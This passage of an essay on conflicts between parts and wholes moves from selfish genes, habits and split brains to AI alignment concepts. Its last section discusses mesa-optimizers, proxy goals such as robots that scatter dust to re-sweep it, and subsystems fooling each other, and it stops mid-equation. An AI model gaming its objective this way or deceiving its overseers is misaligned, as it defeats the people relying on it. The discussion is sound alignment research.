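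$$q' = \frac{2kq(1-q)}{1-q^2} = \frac{2kq}{1+q}$$

The gene's frequency stops changing when 1 + *q* = 2*k*, so it settles at *q* = 2*k* − 1. With *k* = 0.9, the frequency is 0.8 and 64% of offspring die. About 89% of the survivors carry one copy, although it doesn't benefit them.

*Lethal gene drive selects inbreeding* points out that a lethal gene with perfect drive can kill half of a population's offspring if it drives in one sex, and all of them if it drives in both. Its model also gives the losses for weaker drive.

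| Share of offspring inheriting the gene (*k*) | Highest cost at which it can spread, drive in both sexes | Offspring that die, drive in both sexes | Offspring that die, drive in males only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 17% | 4% | 1% |
| 75% | 33% | 25% | 7% |
| 90% | 44% | 64% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

The second column is about harm to carriers with one copy. The last two columns assume that one copy does no harm and that offspring with two copies die.

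A gene that doesn't always kill can do more damage than one that does. *How driving endonuclease genes can be used to combat pests and disease* models artificial driving genes that people might release to shrink pest populations. In its simplest case, the gene spreads through the whole population if having two copies reduces an animal's fitness by less than 2*k* − 1. With *k* = 0.9, a gene that reduced the offspring of animals with two copies by 75% would spread to every animal, and the population would lose 75% of its offspring. A gene that killed all animals with two copies would reduce the population's offspring by only 64%, because each death would also remove two copies of the gene.

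### The t haplotype

Some house mice carry the *t* haplotype, a block of genes on chromosome 17 that mice inherit together. In their survey *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) report that males with one copy pass it to 90% to 100% of their offspring. Some of the haplotype's genes disrupt a protein that sperm need to swim. Another gene produces a version of that protein that partly restores swimming, but only in sperm that carry the *t* haplotype.

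Females pass the *t* haplotype to half of their offspring, so it drives only in males. Embryos with two copies of the same variant usually die. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found that litters shrank by about 40%, from seven pups to four, when both parents were carriers. The expected loss is 45%, since half of the mother's eggs and 90% of the father's sperm carry the *t* haplotype.

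The effect on whole populations fits the model much less well. With 90% transmission in males, the *t* haplotype should make up a third of the copies of this stretch of chromosome among adults, so two-thirds of adults should carry it. But *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) reports that it makes up only 5% to 15% of copies in wild populations. At those frequencies, the model implies that between about 0.5% and 4% of embryos die, compared with 20% at the predicted frequency.

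Manser and colleagues tried to explain the difference with data from a barn near Zurich, where mice could come and go. They tested 2,177 pups over five and a half years. The frequency of the *t* haplotype fell from 24% among the first 50 adults to about 4.5%, even though male carriers passed it to 90% of their offspring and female carriers lived longer than other females.

Females may limit the spread of the *t* haplotype by mating with more than one male. The haplotype disables a carrier's sperm that lack it, leaving him with only about 56% as many working sperm as another male. This makes little difference if the female mates only with him, but otherwise his sperm have to compete with another male's. If only sperm numbers mattered, he would get about 36% of the fertilisations. In a laboratory experiment, carriers fathered only 19% of the pups in litters shared with another male, so their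 remaining sperm may also be worse at competing.

In the model, if carriers' sperm are fewer but no worse in quality, the proportion of carriers falls by only about 20%, even when every female mates twice. Simulations with frequent multiple mating and a large disadvantage in sperm quality matched the decline in the barn much better. But the 19% came from only four litters, and an earlier study had found 36%, which is what sperm numbers alone would predict. Manser and colleagues accept that this is the weakest estimate in their model.

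### Medea

Spurrett's example of a gene that spreads against its carriers' interests is *Medea*, which occurs in red flour beetles. *The impact of local population genetic background* (Cash, Robert and colleagues, 2019) describes the current model of *Medea*. A mother with the gene puts a toxin in all her eggs, and only offspring that inherit the gene produce the antidote. If she has one copy and mates with a male that has none, half her offspring die and all the survivors are carriers.

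*Medea*'s share of the population rises only because beetles without it die. Sperm carrying the *t* haplotype fertilise eggs that other sperm would have fertilised, but *Medea* doesn't reach any more offspring than a fair gene would. When *Medea* is rare, few mothers carry it, so few beetles die this way. If it starts at 1% and doesn't otherwise reduce fitness, it will rise to only about 1.01% in a generation, whereas a gene with *k* = 0.9 in both sexes would rise to about 1.8%. At 50%, *Medea* would rise to about 57%. *The distribution and spread of naturally occurring Medea selfish genetic elements* therefore predicts that it will spread only if it doesn't start out extremely rare or reduce its carriers' fitness much.

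Cash and colleagues watched this happen in the laboratory. They started six colonies with beetles from three wild populations in which some beetles had a version called *Medea-1*. Over eight generations, the frequency of *Medea-1* rose in five colonies, in one case from about 19% to 64%. In the sixth it fell from about 16% to 10%, which they attribute to chance in a small population. They also introduced *Medea-1* into beetles from two wild populations that lacked it. It spread in every one of these colonies, so those populations had probably not evolved resistance.

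A gene that suppresses a harmful gene doesn't necessarily benefit the organism. When a beetle with *Medea-1* mates with one that has *H*, the only known suppressor of *Medea*, all their offspring die. *Medea-1* declined in two of three colonies that began with both at 50%. It rose in two of three colonies where it began at 25% and *H* at 50%, although a model had predicted that it would usually fall.

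### Cancer

Cells can also gain at the body's expense, but selection among them happens within one lifetime. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) treats cancer as cheating in the cooperation among cells that makes a body possible. According to the summary of this account in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, cells in a healthy body limit their own division, die when they should, split up the body's work, share resources and maintain their surroundings, while cancer cells cheat in all five areas.

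The arithmetic resembles that of a driving gene. In a tissue that stays the same size, each dividing cell produces two daughters, and on average one of them goes on dividing. Suppose a mutation raises each daughter's chance of dividing again from 50% to 55%. The mutant line then grows by a factor of 1.1 in each round of division, and if it survives the first few rounds, it will reach a million cells after about 145 rounds. The growing tumour harms the body, but for a long time this does little to slow the mutant cells.

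Unlike the *t* haplotype, which can pass to the next generation, a tumour normally dies with its host. Cancer therefore usually has to evolve again in each body, while defences against it can improve over many generations.

Cancer cells may also cooperate with one another, a puzzle that Capp, Thomas and colleagues (2023) examine in *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*. *Principles of cooperation across systems* suggests that advanced cancers may revive some of the arrangements that hold a body together. For example, some cells might stop dividing and help the cells that produced them grow. If this hypothesis is right, cells that have stopped cooperating with the body can begin to form a new whole.

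### Fair transmission and the single-cell start

Organisms work despite such genes and cells partly because transmission is usually fair. As the formula for biased transmission shows, a fairly transmitted gene's success depends on its carriers' success, so thousands of genes can spread by contributing to the same body.

Another reason is that most animals begin life as a single fertilised egg. Apart from new mutations, all the cells in a body then have the same genes, so a liver cell that leaves no descendants of its own still helps pass on its genes if the animal reproduces. If a new animal grew from a clump of its parent's cells, the clump could include fast-dividing mutants, which would keep competing with the other cells in the new body. When an animal starts from a single cell, it inherits a mutation only if the egg or sperm carried it, and it then has to survive with that mutation in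 every cell.

Starting from a single cell does little to stop driving genes, because a fertilised egg still contains two versions of many genes. When the organism later makes eggs or sperm, one version can gain at the other's expense.

### The parliament of genes

Suppressors elsewhere in the genome can limit these gains. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene called *Dox* on the X chromosome disrupts the development of sperm that carry a Y chromosome. When *Dox* is active in a male, more than 80% of his offspring are daughters. According to Presgraves and colleagues, such males are rare because of *Nmy*, a suppressor on another chromosome. *Nmy* is an altered copy of *Dox*, and it produces small pieces of RNA that silence the original.

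Most of the fly's other genes benefit from this. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so when males are scarce, an average son leaves more offspring than an average daughter. A gene on an ordinary chromosome can pass through either sex, so it would do better with more sons. The biologist Egbert Leigh generalised this point as the *parliament of genes*. If a few genes, which he called a *cabal*, gain by harming an organism, most of its other genes, which he called the *commonwealth*, lose. Because the commonwealth is far more numerous, it is likely to evolve a way to suppress the cabal.

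In *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, Scott and West (2019) tested this reasoning with a mathematical model of a *trait distorter*, a gene that increases its own transmission by shifting some trait of the organism away from what is best for the organism. The larger the shift, the more the gene's transmission increases and the fewer offspring its carriers have. Their condition for the gene to spread is equivalent to 2*k*(1 − *s*) > 1.

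They then introduce a suppressor, which reduces its carriers' offspring by a fixed amount, for example because silencing a gene takes energy. It spreads if this reduction is smaller than the one the distorter causes. A suppressor that reduces an animal's offspring by 1% will therefore spread against a distorter that reduces them by 5%, but not against one that reduces them by 0.5%. Suppressors spread against strong distorters, which usually disappear, while weak ones survive and do little harm.

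Distorters also tend to become stronger. A stronger version replaces a weaker one when its extra transmission outweighs the extra offspring lost, and this can continue until the distorter does more harm than suppressing it would. A distorter that stayed weak would last longer, but natural selection favours whichever version does better at the time.

Suppression still takes time, because a suitable mutation has to arise first. Let θ be the fraction of the genome in the cabal, ρ_D the rate at which each gene in the cabal gives rise to new distorters, and ρ_S the rate at which each gene in the commonwealth gives rise to suppressors. For distorters strong enough to provoke suppression, the average distortion over time, as a fraction of its full strength, is approximately

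$$\frac{\theta\,\rho_D}{(1-\theta)\,\rho_S}$$

The average distortion is the rate at which distorters arise multiplied by how long each one goes unsuppressed. A larger genome produces more distorters but also produces suppressors sooner, so its size cancels out. Scott and West estimate that the genes that would gain from a surplus of daughters make up about 4% of a woman's genome. If distorters and suppressors arise at equal rates per gene, the average distortion is about 4% of its full strength. If suppressors arise ten times less often, it is about 42%. The rest of the genome has an advantage because it has more places where a suppressor can arise, but this may not be enough if suppressors are hard to produce.

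The formula assumes that only one distorter spreads through a population at a time. In simulations where several could spread at once, Scott and West found that genome size and mutation rate did matter when the cabal was large, but they argue that real cabals are usually small.

Several findings in fruit flies support the model. Wild populations of *D. simulans* with stronger sex-ratio distortion also tend to have stronger suppression, and in laboratory populations of two species, suppression evolved when a distorter was present. Crosses between species can produce very uneven sex ratios by separating distorters from their suppressors. A species can therefore look free of conflict while containing distorters that would skew the sex ratio without their suppressors. Presgraves and colleagues warn that hidden drivers like these make the best-known cases a poor guide to how common drive is.

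The model excludes the *t* haplotype because it gains by disabling rival sperm, and the deaths of embryos with two copies don't help it. The model also excludes *Segregation Distorter*, a driving gene complex in the fruit fly *D. melanogaster*, for the same reason. Both could still provoke suppression, because they harm the animals that other genes depend on. Chang, Handler and colleagues (*Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, 2025) surveyed 90 strains of that fly and found that suppressors were widespread. But Presgraves and colleagues know of none for the *t* haplotype, and *Ancient gene drives* notes that some driving genes may have persisted at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years. Manser and colleagues suggest that multiple mating may have kept the *t* haplotype rare enough that mice never needed a suppressor.

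Scott and West define the individual's interest as the majority interest within its genome, so a cabal can never exceed half of the genome. On this definition, the organism's goal is the outcome that most of its genes promote by spreading, rather than something separate from the genes. The unity of purpose that Okasha requires of an agent then depends on how well the majority can enforce that goal.

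### Conditions outside biology

Parts of other systems can come to diverge in a similar way under three conditions. The parts must vary, some must be able to succeed by a local measure that leaves out harm to the whole, and the rest of the system must be slow or poorly placed to stop them.

The dieter's app could meet all three conditions if its developers chose versions by how many taps they got. Taps would then play the role that extra transmission plays for a driving gene. The dieter could object only to harm she noticed, and she might reasonably not check the app if an occasional bad recommendation wasn't worth the effort of avoiding. Genes that distort transmission only weakly survive for the same reason. Otto's notebook doesn't fit this pattern, because nobody selected it from a range of notebooks.

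The comparison also has limits. A gene's success is easy to define because genes leave copies, but a habit or a piece of software may not copy itself, so something else has to determine which versions last. The app also has no obvious equivalent of the other genes that suppress a selfish one, since the dieter's other apps lose nothing when it misleads her. Conflicts among genes also don't establish that a mind has internal conflicts, which would need separate evidence.

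## Systems in one mind that pull against each other

A dieter may order a pizza while knowing that she would do better to cook. People often say that part of her wanted the pizza. This would be literally true if her mind contained a system that aims at pizza while the rest of her aims at losing weight. But she might instead be a single agent who wants both and sometimes chooses badly, or who changes her mind when she gets hungry.

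### Davidson's partitions

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) that we cannot explain some irrational actions without dividing the mind. In an example he took from Freud, a man trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home he worries that the branch is sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, walks back and puts the branch back where he tripped over it.

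The man has a reason for going back, so his action need not be irrational. But Davidson supposes that the man has weighed his worry against the time and trouble and judged that he should stay on the tram. The man also accepts that people should do what they judge best overall. If he goes back anyway, his wish to move the branch must also have made him ignore this principle, and wanting to move a branch is no reason to ignore the principle.

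One person's wishes often affect another person in this way. In another of Davidson's examples, someone who wants a neighbour to come into his garden grows a beautiful flower there. The neighbour longs to see it and comes in. The gardener's wish caused this longing but wasn't the neighbour's reason for anything. Davidson concluded that the same thing can happen within one person if the mind contains partly independent structures of beliefs and desires, which are reasons for one another within a structure but only causes across structures.

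Davidson allowed these structures to share beliefs and didn't require them to be independent agents. On his account, a boundary lies wherever one mental state causes another without being a reason for it, so he didn't tie the structures to regions of the brain. The man on the tram might be divided for only one afternoon, and the wish that makes him go back is his own.

Davidson also held that a state counts as a belief only because of its rational connections to the person's other beliefs, a view called *holism*. In *不合理な信念はいかにして説明されるか?* ("How can irrational beliefs be explained?"), Masako Ota (2005) objects that dividing the mind seems inconsistent with holism, and argues that a person's motives explain irrational beliefs more simply. Davidson could answer that the connections still hold within each structure, but the more complete he makes each structure, the more it resembles a second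 mind.

This dispute is about what an explanation of irrationality needs. Settling it wouldn't show whether anything in the dieter's head keeps pushing her toward pizza when the rest of her no longer wants it. To find that out, someone has to change what an agent wants and watch how the agent then behaves.

### Habits and plans

Psychologists have tested whether rats press a lever because they want the food it delivers. If they do, they should press less once they stop wanting that food. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson, who let rats earn one kind of food with a lever and gave them another kind for free. Then, away from the lever, they gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods. Rats with an aversion to the lever's food later pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free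 food. The lever delivered nothing during this test, so the rats couldn't have learned to press less from new results. They must have remembered which food the lever used to deliver and pressed less because they no longer wanted it.

Adams (1982) then gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before making them averse to the food. The rats with 100 presses pressed less afterward, but the rats with 500 pressed as much as they would have for food they still wanted. Researchers call such a response a *habit*, meaning that the surroundings trigger it whether or not the animal still wants the result.

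Long training doesn't always produce habits. Colwill and Rescorla found that rats that could choose between actions that earned different foods still acted according to which food they wanted, even after extensive training. Klossek and colleagues found a similar effect of choice in 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of two butterflies, each of which started clips from a different cartoon series. Half the children saw both butterflies on every trial, and the other half saw one at a time. The experimenters then made one series boring by playing its three clips five times over. Children who had been able to choose now preferred the butterfly for the other series, but those who had seen one butterfly at a time showed no such preference. Each child had seen only about ten clips from each series, so behavior can be insensitive to what a child wants without hundreds of repetitions.

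Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain such results with a model of two controllers. One works out where an action will lead and how good that outcome is now. The other only stores a value *Q* for each action and corrects it after every result:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

*r* is the reward just received, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the stored value changes. If a pellet is worth 1 and α is 0.1, the value of pressing rises from 0 to 0.1 after one rewarded press, 0.65 after ten and more than 0.99 after fifty. If the rat then comes to dislike the pellets, the planning controller can lower its estimate at once, but the stored value stays above 0.99 until the rat presses again. No pellets arrive in the test, so the stored value then falls only as fast as it would in a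 rat that still liked them.

Storing values takes little computation, while planning is slow but makes better use of experience. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever of the two should be more accurate at the time. Stored values are unreliable at first because they need many results to settle, whereas planning requires long calculations that introduce errors further training doesn't remove. Control should therefore pass from planning to stored values as training goes on.

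Brain damage can impair one kind of control without the other. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn to press normally but don't form habits. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum makes even briefly trained rats insensitive to what they want. The children's results are harder to explain with the model, because only one group was insensitive even though both had seen about the same number of clips.

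### Failures to produce habits in people

If the same model applies to people, long practice should make them inflexible too. Tricomi and colleagues reported this effect in 2009. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for that snack than those who had trained for one day.

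De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to produce such an effect, including two that repeated Tricomi's experiment. In the first experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to one wrist or the other. Some had two training trials with each warning signal, and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one of the shock generators. On average, the students reduced their responses to the warning for that side by 74% and to the other by 2%, with no significant difference between short and long training. A version with loud noises and up to 96 trials for each signal also gave no clear evidence that training produced habits.

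In one attempt to repeat Tricomi's experiment, the three-day group averaged 11,407 presses in training and the one-day group averaged 2,105. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they had just eaten. The data were 3.7 times as likely if training length had no effect on this reduction as if it had one. The three-day group was more likely to agree that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", so pressing may have come to feel more automatic while still depending on what they wanted.

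De Wit and colleagues warn against reading too much into these failures. Longer training might have worked, and participants in all five experiments sometimes responded for things they no longer wanted. In the two repeat attempts, the experimenters also reminded participants every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. Tricomi's team had given that reminder only on the first day.

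The failures also affect how to interpret compulsive behaviour. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to keep responding for an outcome after it loses its value. One explanation is that they form unusually strong habits, but de Wit and colleagues think weak planning may be responsible. Someone may therefore repeatedly act against her own goals because she plans poorly, without having a powerful rival system inside her.

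Other researchers have since had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training did produce habits when people played a game on their phones. But the behaviour of the most engaged players still tended to depend on what they wanted, even though they had more training and rewards. An exploratory analysis also linked learning from stored values to goal-directed behaviour rather than to habits, which does not fit easily with a model that explains habits by stored values. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responses within about an hour, but about half the participants in one experiment and 30% in another had to be excluded.

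### Whether a habit has a goal

An overtrained rat presses a lever for food it doesn't want, so its habit seems to have a goal that diverges from the rat's. An experimenter could test this by rewiring the lever so that pressing it keeps food away. The rat would stop pressing if the habit aimed at food, but would continue if the sight of the lever simply triggered the response. A thermostat wired to a cooler would likewise keep turning it on in a cold room.

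After enough new results, the rat's stored value would fall and the pressing would fade. So the process that learns habits does adjust towards whatever has recently brought reward, as training did for the programs that Kenton and colleagues considered. A habit has a function, which is to repeat what has worked without the effort of planning, while the process that learns it has a goal in the thin sense.

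That goal normally matches the rat's. If the rat eats a pellet it has come to dislike, the bad taste weakens the habit of pressing. Until then, the habit is like an entry in Otto's notebook that became wrong when the museum moved. It leads to a mistake that serves no other goal.

Spurrett, in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* (2016), makes a similar point about systems for habit and planning in general. He regards them as a division of labour between a system that needs little computation and one that needs more, even when they prompt different actions. He thinks two parts of a mind are agents in conflict only if they have incompatible preferences about what the whole agent does, and some way of acting on them. Systems can oppose each other without meeting this condition. For example, the body has separate receptors for being too hot and too cold, but both serve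 its single interest in staying within a safe range.

### Ainslie's competing interests

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thought that minds do contain incompatible preferences, and that they come from how people value delayed rewards. He used a formula for the present value *V* of a reward of size *A* after a delay *D*:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

The number *k* measures how steeply value falls with delay. Suppose *k* is 1 per day, and someone can have either 50 units of reward in 10 days or 100 in 15 days. Today the smaller reward is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, to her and the larger is worth 100/16, or 6.25, so she prefers the larger. Ten days later, the smaller reward is available immediately and is worth 50. The larger is five days away and is worth 100/6, or about 16.7, so she now prefers the smaller.

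| Days until the smaller reward | Value of the smaller | Value of the larger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.25 |
| 7 | 6.25 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 16.7 |

She changes her mind four days before the smaller reward, although she has learned nothing new about either reward. The change depends on the shape of the curve. If each day of delay instead reduced a reward's value by 10%, the larger reward would always be worth about 1.18 times as much as the smaller, so she would always prefer it.

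In *Picoeconomics* (1992), Ainslie interpreted such reversals as a contest between *interests*, groups of mental processes encouraged by different rewards. The dieter would have a short-range interest in pizza and a long-range interest in losing weight. Neither can eliminate the other, because each gets a turn to control what she does. The long-range interest can act early, for example by having her delete the takeaway app on Monday. It can also get her to treat tonight's choice as a precedent for later ones.

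The formula shows how a precedent could help. Two days before the smaller reward is due, it is worth 16.7 and the larger one only 12.5. But suppose she sees this as the first of five such choices, ten days apart, and expects to choose the same way each time. Together, the five smaller rewards are worth about 25.4 and the five larger ones about 26.3, so she should wait.

All of this also fits a single agent whose preferences change over time. On Monday, while she still prefers to lose weight, she could predict that she will want pizza on Friday and delete the app. She could also add up the same series of rewards. Spurrett notes that this kind of discounting can be a quirk of one system that makes all of a person's choices. Economists have also disagreed about this. Thaler and Shefrin modelled self-control as a conflict between a far-sighted "planner" and a short-sighted "doer".

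The reversal itself gives no reason to prefer either reading. They differ most clearly over what happens on Monday. If the short-range interest is a lasting part with its own goal, it might act that day to protect Friday's pizza, such as by leading her to remember that the app also delivers salad. If she made such excuses only when they kept the pizza available, that would favour Ainslie's reading, though a single agent who was already tempted might make excuses too.

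### Selfish goals

The psychologists Julie Huang and John Bargh gave a different account of inner conflict in *The Selfish Goal* (2014). They argued that a goal, once activated, directs a person's attention and behaviour towards its own end, sometimes without her awareness and at some cost to her other interests. They borrowed the idea from Dawkins's account of genes. In their account, the competing parts are the goals themselves, so it doesn't require a separate part of the mind to hold each goal.

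Much of the support for this view came from *goal priming*, in which experimenters try to activate a goal with a subtle cue. In 2001, Bargh and colleagues reported that people did better at word puzzles after an earlier puzzle exposed them to words such as "win" and "succeed". Christine Harris and colleagues repeated two of these experiments in 2013 and found no effect. A 2016 meta-analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues found a small average effect of word cues on behaviour across many studies, but such averages are too high when researchers don't publish studies that find no effect.

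Even a reliable effect would be weak evidence that goals are selfish. Someone who tries harder at a puzzle after reading "succeed" probably wanted to do well anyway. To show divergence, an experimenter would have to activate a goal that conflicts with something the person cares about more, and find that it still directs their behaviour. Huang and Bargh's theory could be true of the dieter even if reading a word never improved anyone's performance on a puzzle, but it would need other evidence.

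### Unruly hands and divided brains

In some neurological patients, one hand seems to act against their intentions, a condition called anarchic or alien hand. It sometimes follows an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who know what they want to wear but find one hand reaching for something else. They complain of a disobedient limb and don't report a second personality. Their reports may not rule one out, because speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, and the right may be moving the hand.

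If someone slid the unwanted shirt along the bed, the hand would presumably follow it. Its reaching would then have a goal in the thin sense, but that goal might only be to grasp whatever was in view. A doctor could learn more by hiding the shirt and seeing whether the hand searched for it or took something else nearby.

One patient seems to offer stronger evidence of separate goals. In 1977, Joseph LeDoux, Michael Gazzaniga and a colleague described a young man known as P.S., who said he wanted to be a draughtsman. When they asked only his right hemisphere what he wanted to be, his left hand spelled out "automobile race" with lettered tiles. However, P.S. was unusual in having a right hemisphere that could spell, and people with undivided brains also give different answers to this question on different days.

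Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the idea that a divided brain contains two conscious minds. In a 2017 study, they showed two split-brain patients objects in various positions. On the usual account, the left hemisphere sees only the right side of the scene and controls speech and the right hand, so the patients shouldn't have been able to report objects on the left aloud or with the right hand. But both could report objects anywhere in view, whether they answered aloud or with either hand, though they couldn't compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto's team concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues similarly concluded that automatic processes are split while conscious ones remain unified.

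Not everyone draws that conclusion. *Hemispheric disparity theory* presents the problem as three statements that can't all be true: each person has one mind, produced by one integrated brain; divided hemispheres have separate experiences; and these patients' experience is largely unified. Sperry rejected the third statement, while *Hemispheric disparity theory* rejects the first and holds that the conscious mind only appears unified, even in people who have not had the operation.

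The number of conscious minds doesn't determine the number of goals, since two minds could share all their goals, and a single mind might have a hand that acted on a different goal. Pinto's results count more directly against the idea that each hemisphere uses its own hand for its own purposes, because patients could respond with either hand to stimuli on either side of the visual field. Where patients do show conflicting goals, the surgery may have caused the conflict, so it isn't clear that ordinary people have it too.

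### Local rewards and divided genes

Spurrett suggests in his paper on cuckoos that a part of a healthy mind could acquire a goal that conflicts with the person's own if that part learned from its own rewards. The learning behind habits may come close to this. If a near miss on a slot machine is rewarding in itself, near misses could strengthen the player's habit of pressing the button even as she loses money. Her regret the next morning would come too late to weaken the habit much. Ainslie's interests would be another example if they exist. But Spurrett's argument is conditional and doesn't establish that anyone's mind contains such agents.

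Some biologists have suggested that genes could divide a mind more directly. Even without biased transmission, the genes a person inherits from her mother can benefit from different behaviour than those she inherits from her father. W. D. Hamilton thought such conflicts showed that people are not even in principle "consistent wholes", and Robert Trivers wrote that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". David Haig developed the idea in most detail.

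Haig gives the example of Bob and his half-sister Maddy, who have the same mother but different fathers. A gene that Bob got from his mother has a one in two chance of being in Maddy too, so it gains when he helps her if her benefit is more than twice his loss. A gene from his father isn't in Maddy, so it gains nothing from any sacrifice he makes for her. If Bob's genes couldn't act differently depending on which parent they came from, each would have a one in four chance of being in Maddy, and would gain only if her benefit were more than four times his loss. So when Bob can give up 1 to provide her with 3, the genes from his mother gain if he helps, but his genome as a whole does not.

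*Genomic imprinting* lets some genes act according to which parent they came from. Chemical marks in the egg or sperm change how active a gene will be in the offspring. In mice, the father's copy of *Igf2* promotes growth in the womb, which takes more from the mother. The mother's copy of *Igf2r* breaks down the growth factor that *Igf2* produces. When both copies are active, their effects on growth largely cancel out.

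Conflicts like this are a problem for Scott and West's definition of an individual's interest as the majority interest within its genome, because genes from the mother and father may be evenly matched. *Genetic dissent and individual compromise* (2014) notes that there may be no dominant faction in some dealings among relatives, and suggests thinking of the organism as an arbiter between competing interests.

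Spurrett accepts that these conflicts exist but denies that they make people inconsistent. Suppose the father's genes make a baby cry more, so that it gets more from its mother, and the mother's genes make it cry less. The baby will still have a definite tendency to cry, just as a mouse with *Igf2* and *Igf2r* has a definite size. This tendency may not best serve all the baby's genes together, but that doesn't make the baby inconsistent.

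Spurrett also doubts that gene conflict builds subagents. If one system chooses all of a person's actions, imprinted genes can change its preferences by adding a new one or making an existing one stronger or weaker. Two genes may waste energy cancelling each other's effects, but their conflict over how the system is built need not leave a conflict inside it. Imprinting changes how active genes are, and he thinks it highly implausible that this could construct whole new systems to represent each parent's genes.

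But it might change the balance between systems that already exist. Experimenters have made mouse embryos by mixing normal cells with cells whose genes came only from a mother or only from a father. Cells with only a father's genes contributed more to the hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger and other basic drives, and little to the cortex. Cells with only a mother's genes did the reverse. Haig suggested that this might correspond roughly to the old division between passion and reason, though he called any interpretation of the mouse results wild speculation.

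Spurrett thinks brain regions could become *proxies* for competing genes if larger regions have more influence on behaviour and each parent's genes benefit from a different region's influence. The size of someone's hypothalamus would then depend partly on a conflict between those genes over how much it should affect what she does. But the hypothalamus would not have the genes' ends as its own goal, just as Otto's notebook does not have the café owner's goal.

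## Learned parts of AI systems

AI researchers can copy a trained network, change one part and give both copies the same tests. Nobody can do this with a person, so evidence about parts should be easier to get from AI systems than from minds. But much of the writing on AI goals is about how a whole network's goals differ from the score its developers trained it on, rather than how a part's goals differ from the network's.

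### Two gaps

Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve a score. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this process the *base optimizer* and the score the *base objective*. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained network that itself searches through possible outputs or plans, and its *mesa-objective* is the standard by which it picks among them. A trained network need not be a mesa-optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues think image classifiers generally aren't.

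The mesa-objective can differ from the base objective because a network only has to score well in training. Suppose developers reward a network for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and developers couldn't tell which until they tested it in a maze with blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *proxy alignment* for a network that pursues a stand-in for the base objective. One of their imagined cleaning robots aims to sweep dusty floors as often as it can, so it keeps the floors clean until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again. Another aims to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, and cleans well until it finds that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant instead.

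Neither robot has a part that works against the rest of it. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that runs a search, and they warn that it does not mean a subagent inside the network.

Demski and Garrabrant use the term *subsystem alignment* for the problem of keeping an agent's subsystems from working at cross purposes. In one example, which they admit is unrealistic, one subsystem forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, fooling the first may be easier for it than doing well. They think a similar problem could arise whenever an agent divides up its work. In another example, an agent building a house has a subsystem that builds the stairs. That subsystem can't carry the whole goal of building a house, or the house-builder would contain another house-builder. It needs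 a simpler goal that still serves the larger one, and nobody knows in general how to ask a subsystem to do something without also encouraging it merely to convince the wider system that it has.

When a trained network is used inside a larger system, a gap between the network's behavior and its training objective becomes a gap between a part's behavior and the goal of the whole. Suppose an engineer installs the maze network as the navigation module of a robot that delivers parcels. The robot checks whether each parcel has arrived and tries again if it hasn't, so it has the goal of delivering parcels, at least in the thin sense. But in a building with blue doors and red fire extinguishers, the module steers the robot to the extinguishers.

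A module can diverge from the robot without diverging from its base objective, and the reverse is also possible. If the engineer had trained the module to reach doors as fast as possible, it might do exactly that and break every fragile parcel on the way. It would then match its base objective but still diverge from the robot. In a building where doors are the only red things, a module that seeks red instead of doors would diverge from its base objective but do the robot no harm.

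### The argument from joint training

Developers don't always build systems from separate modules. They often train everything together, and there is a good argument that this prevents parts from diverging. If *L* is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the whole system is doing, then training changes the parameters θᵢ of each module by

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

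where η sets the size of the step. Each module moves in whatever direction reduces the loss of the whole. If one began to promote some other outcome at the system's expense, the loss would rise and later steps would undo the change.

A jointly trained module is like a fairly transmitted gene. It has no score of its own, so it can't do well while the system does badly, whereas the *t* haplotype can spread despite harming the mice that carry it. This is a strong reason not to expect the layers of an ordinary network to behave like selfish genes.

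However, the loss measures behaviour only on the training cases. As Hubinger and colleagues put it, the base optimizer selects a network for its output and not for the objective behind that output. A small calculation shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the maze network gives each object a score and heads for the highest. It uses two detectors: one gives a signal of 1 for a door, and the other gives a signal of 3 for anything red, because colour is easier to read from an image. The score is

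$$\text{score} = w_d \times (\text{door signal}) + w_r \times (\text{red signal})$$

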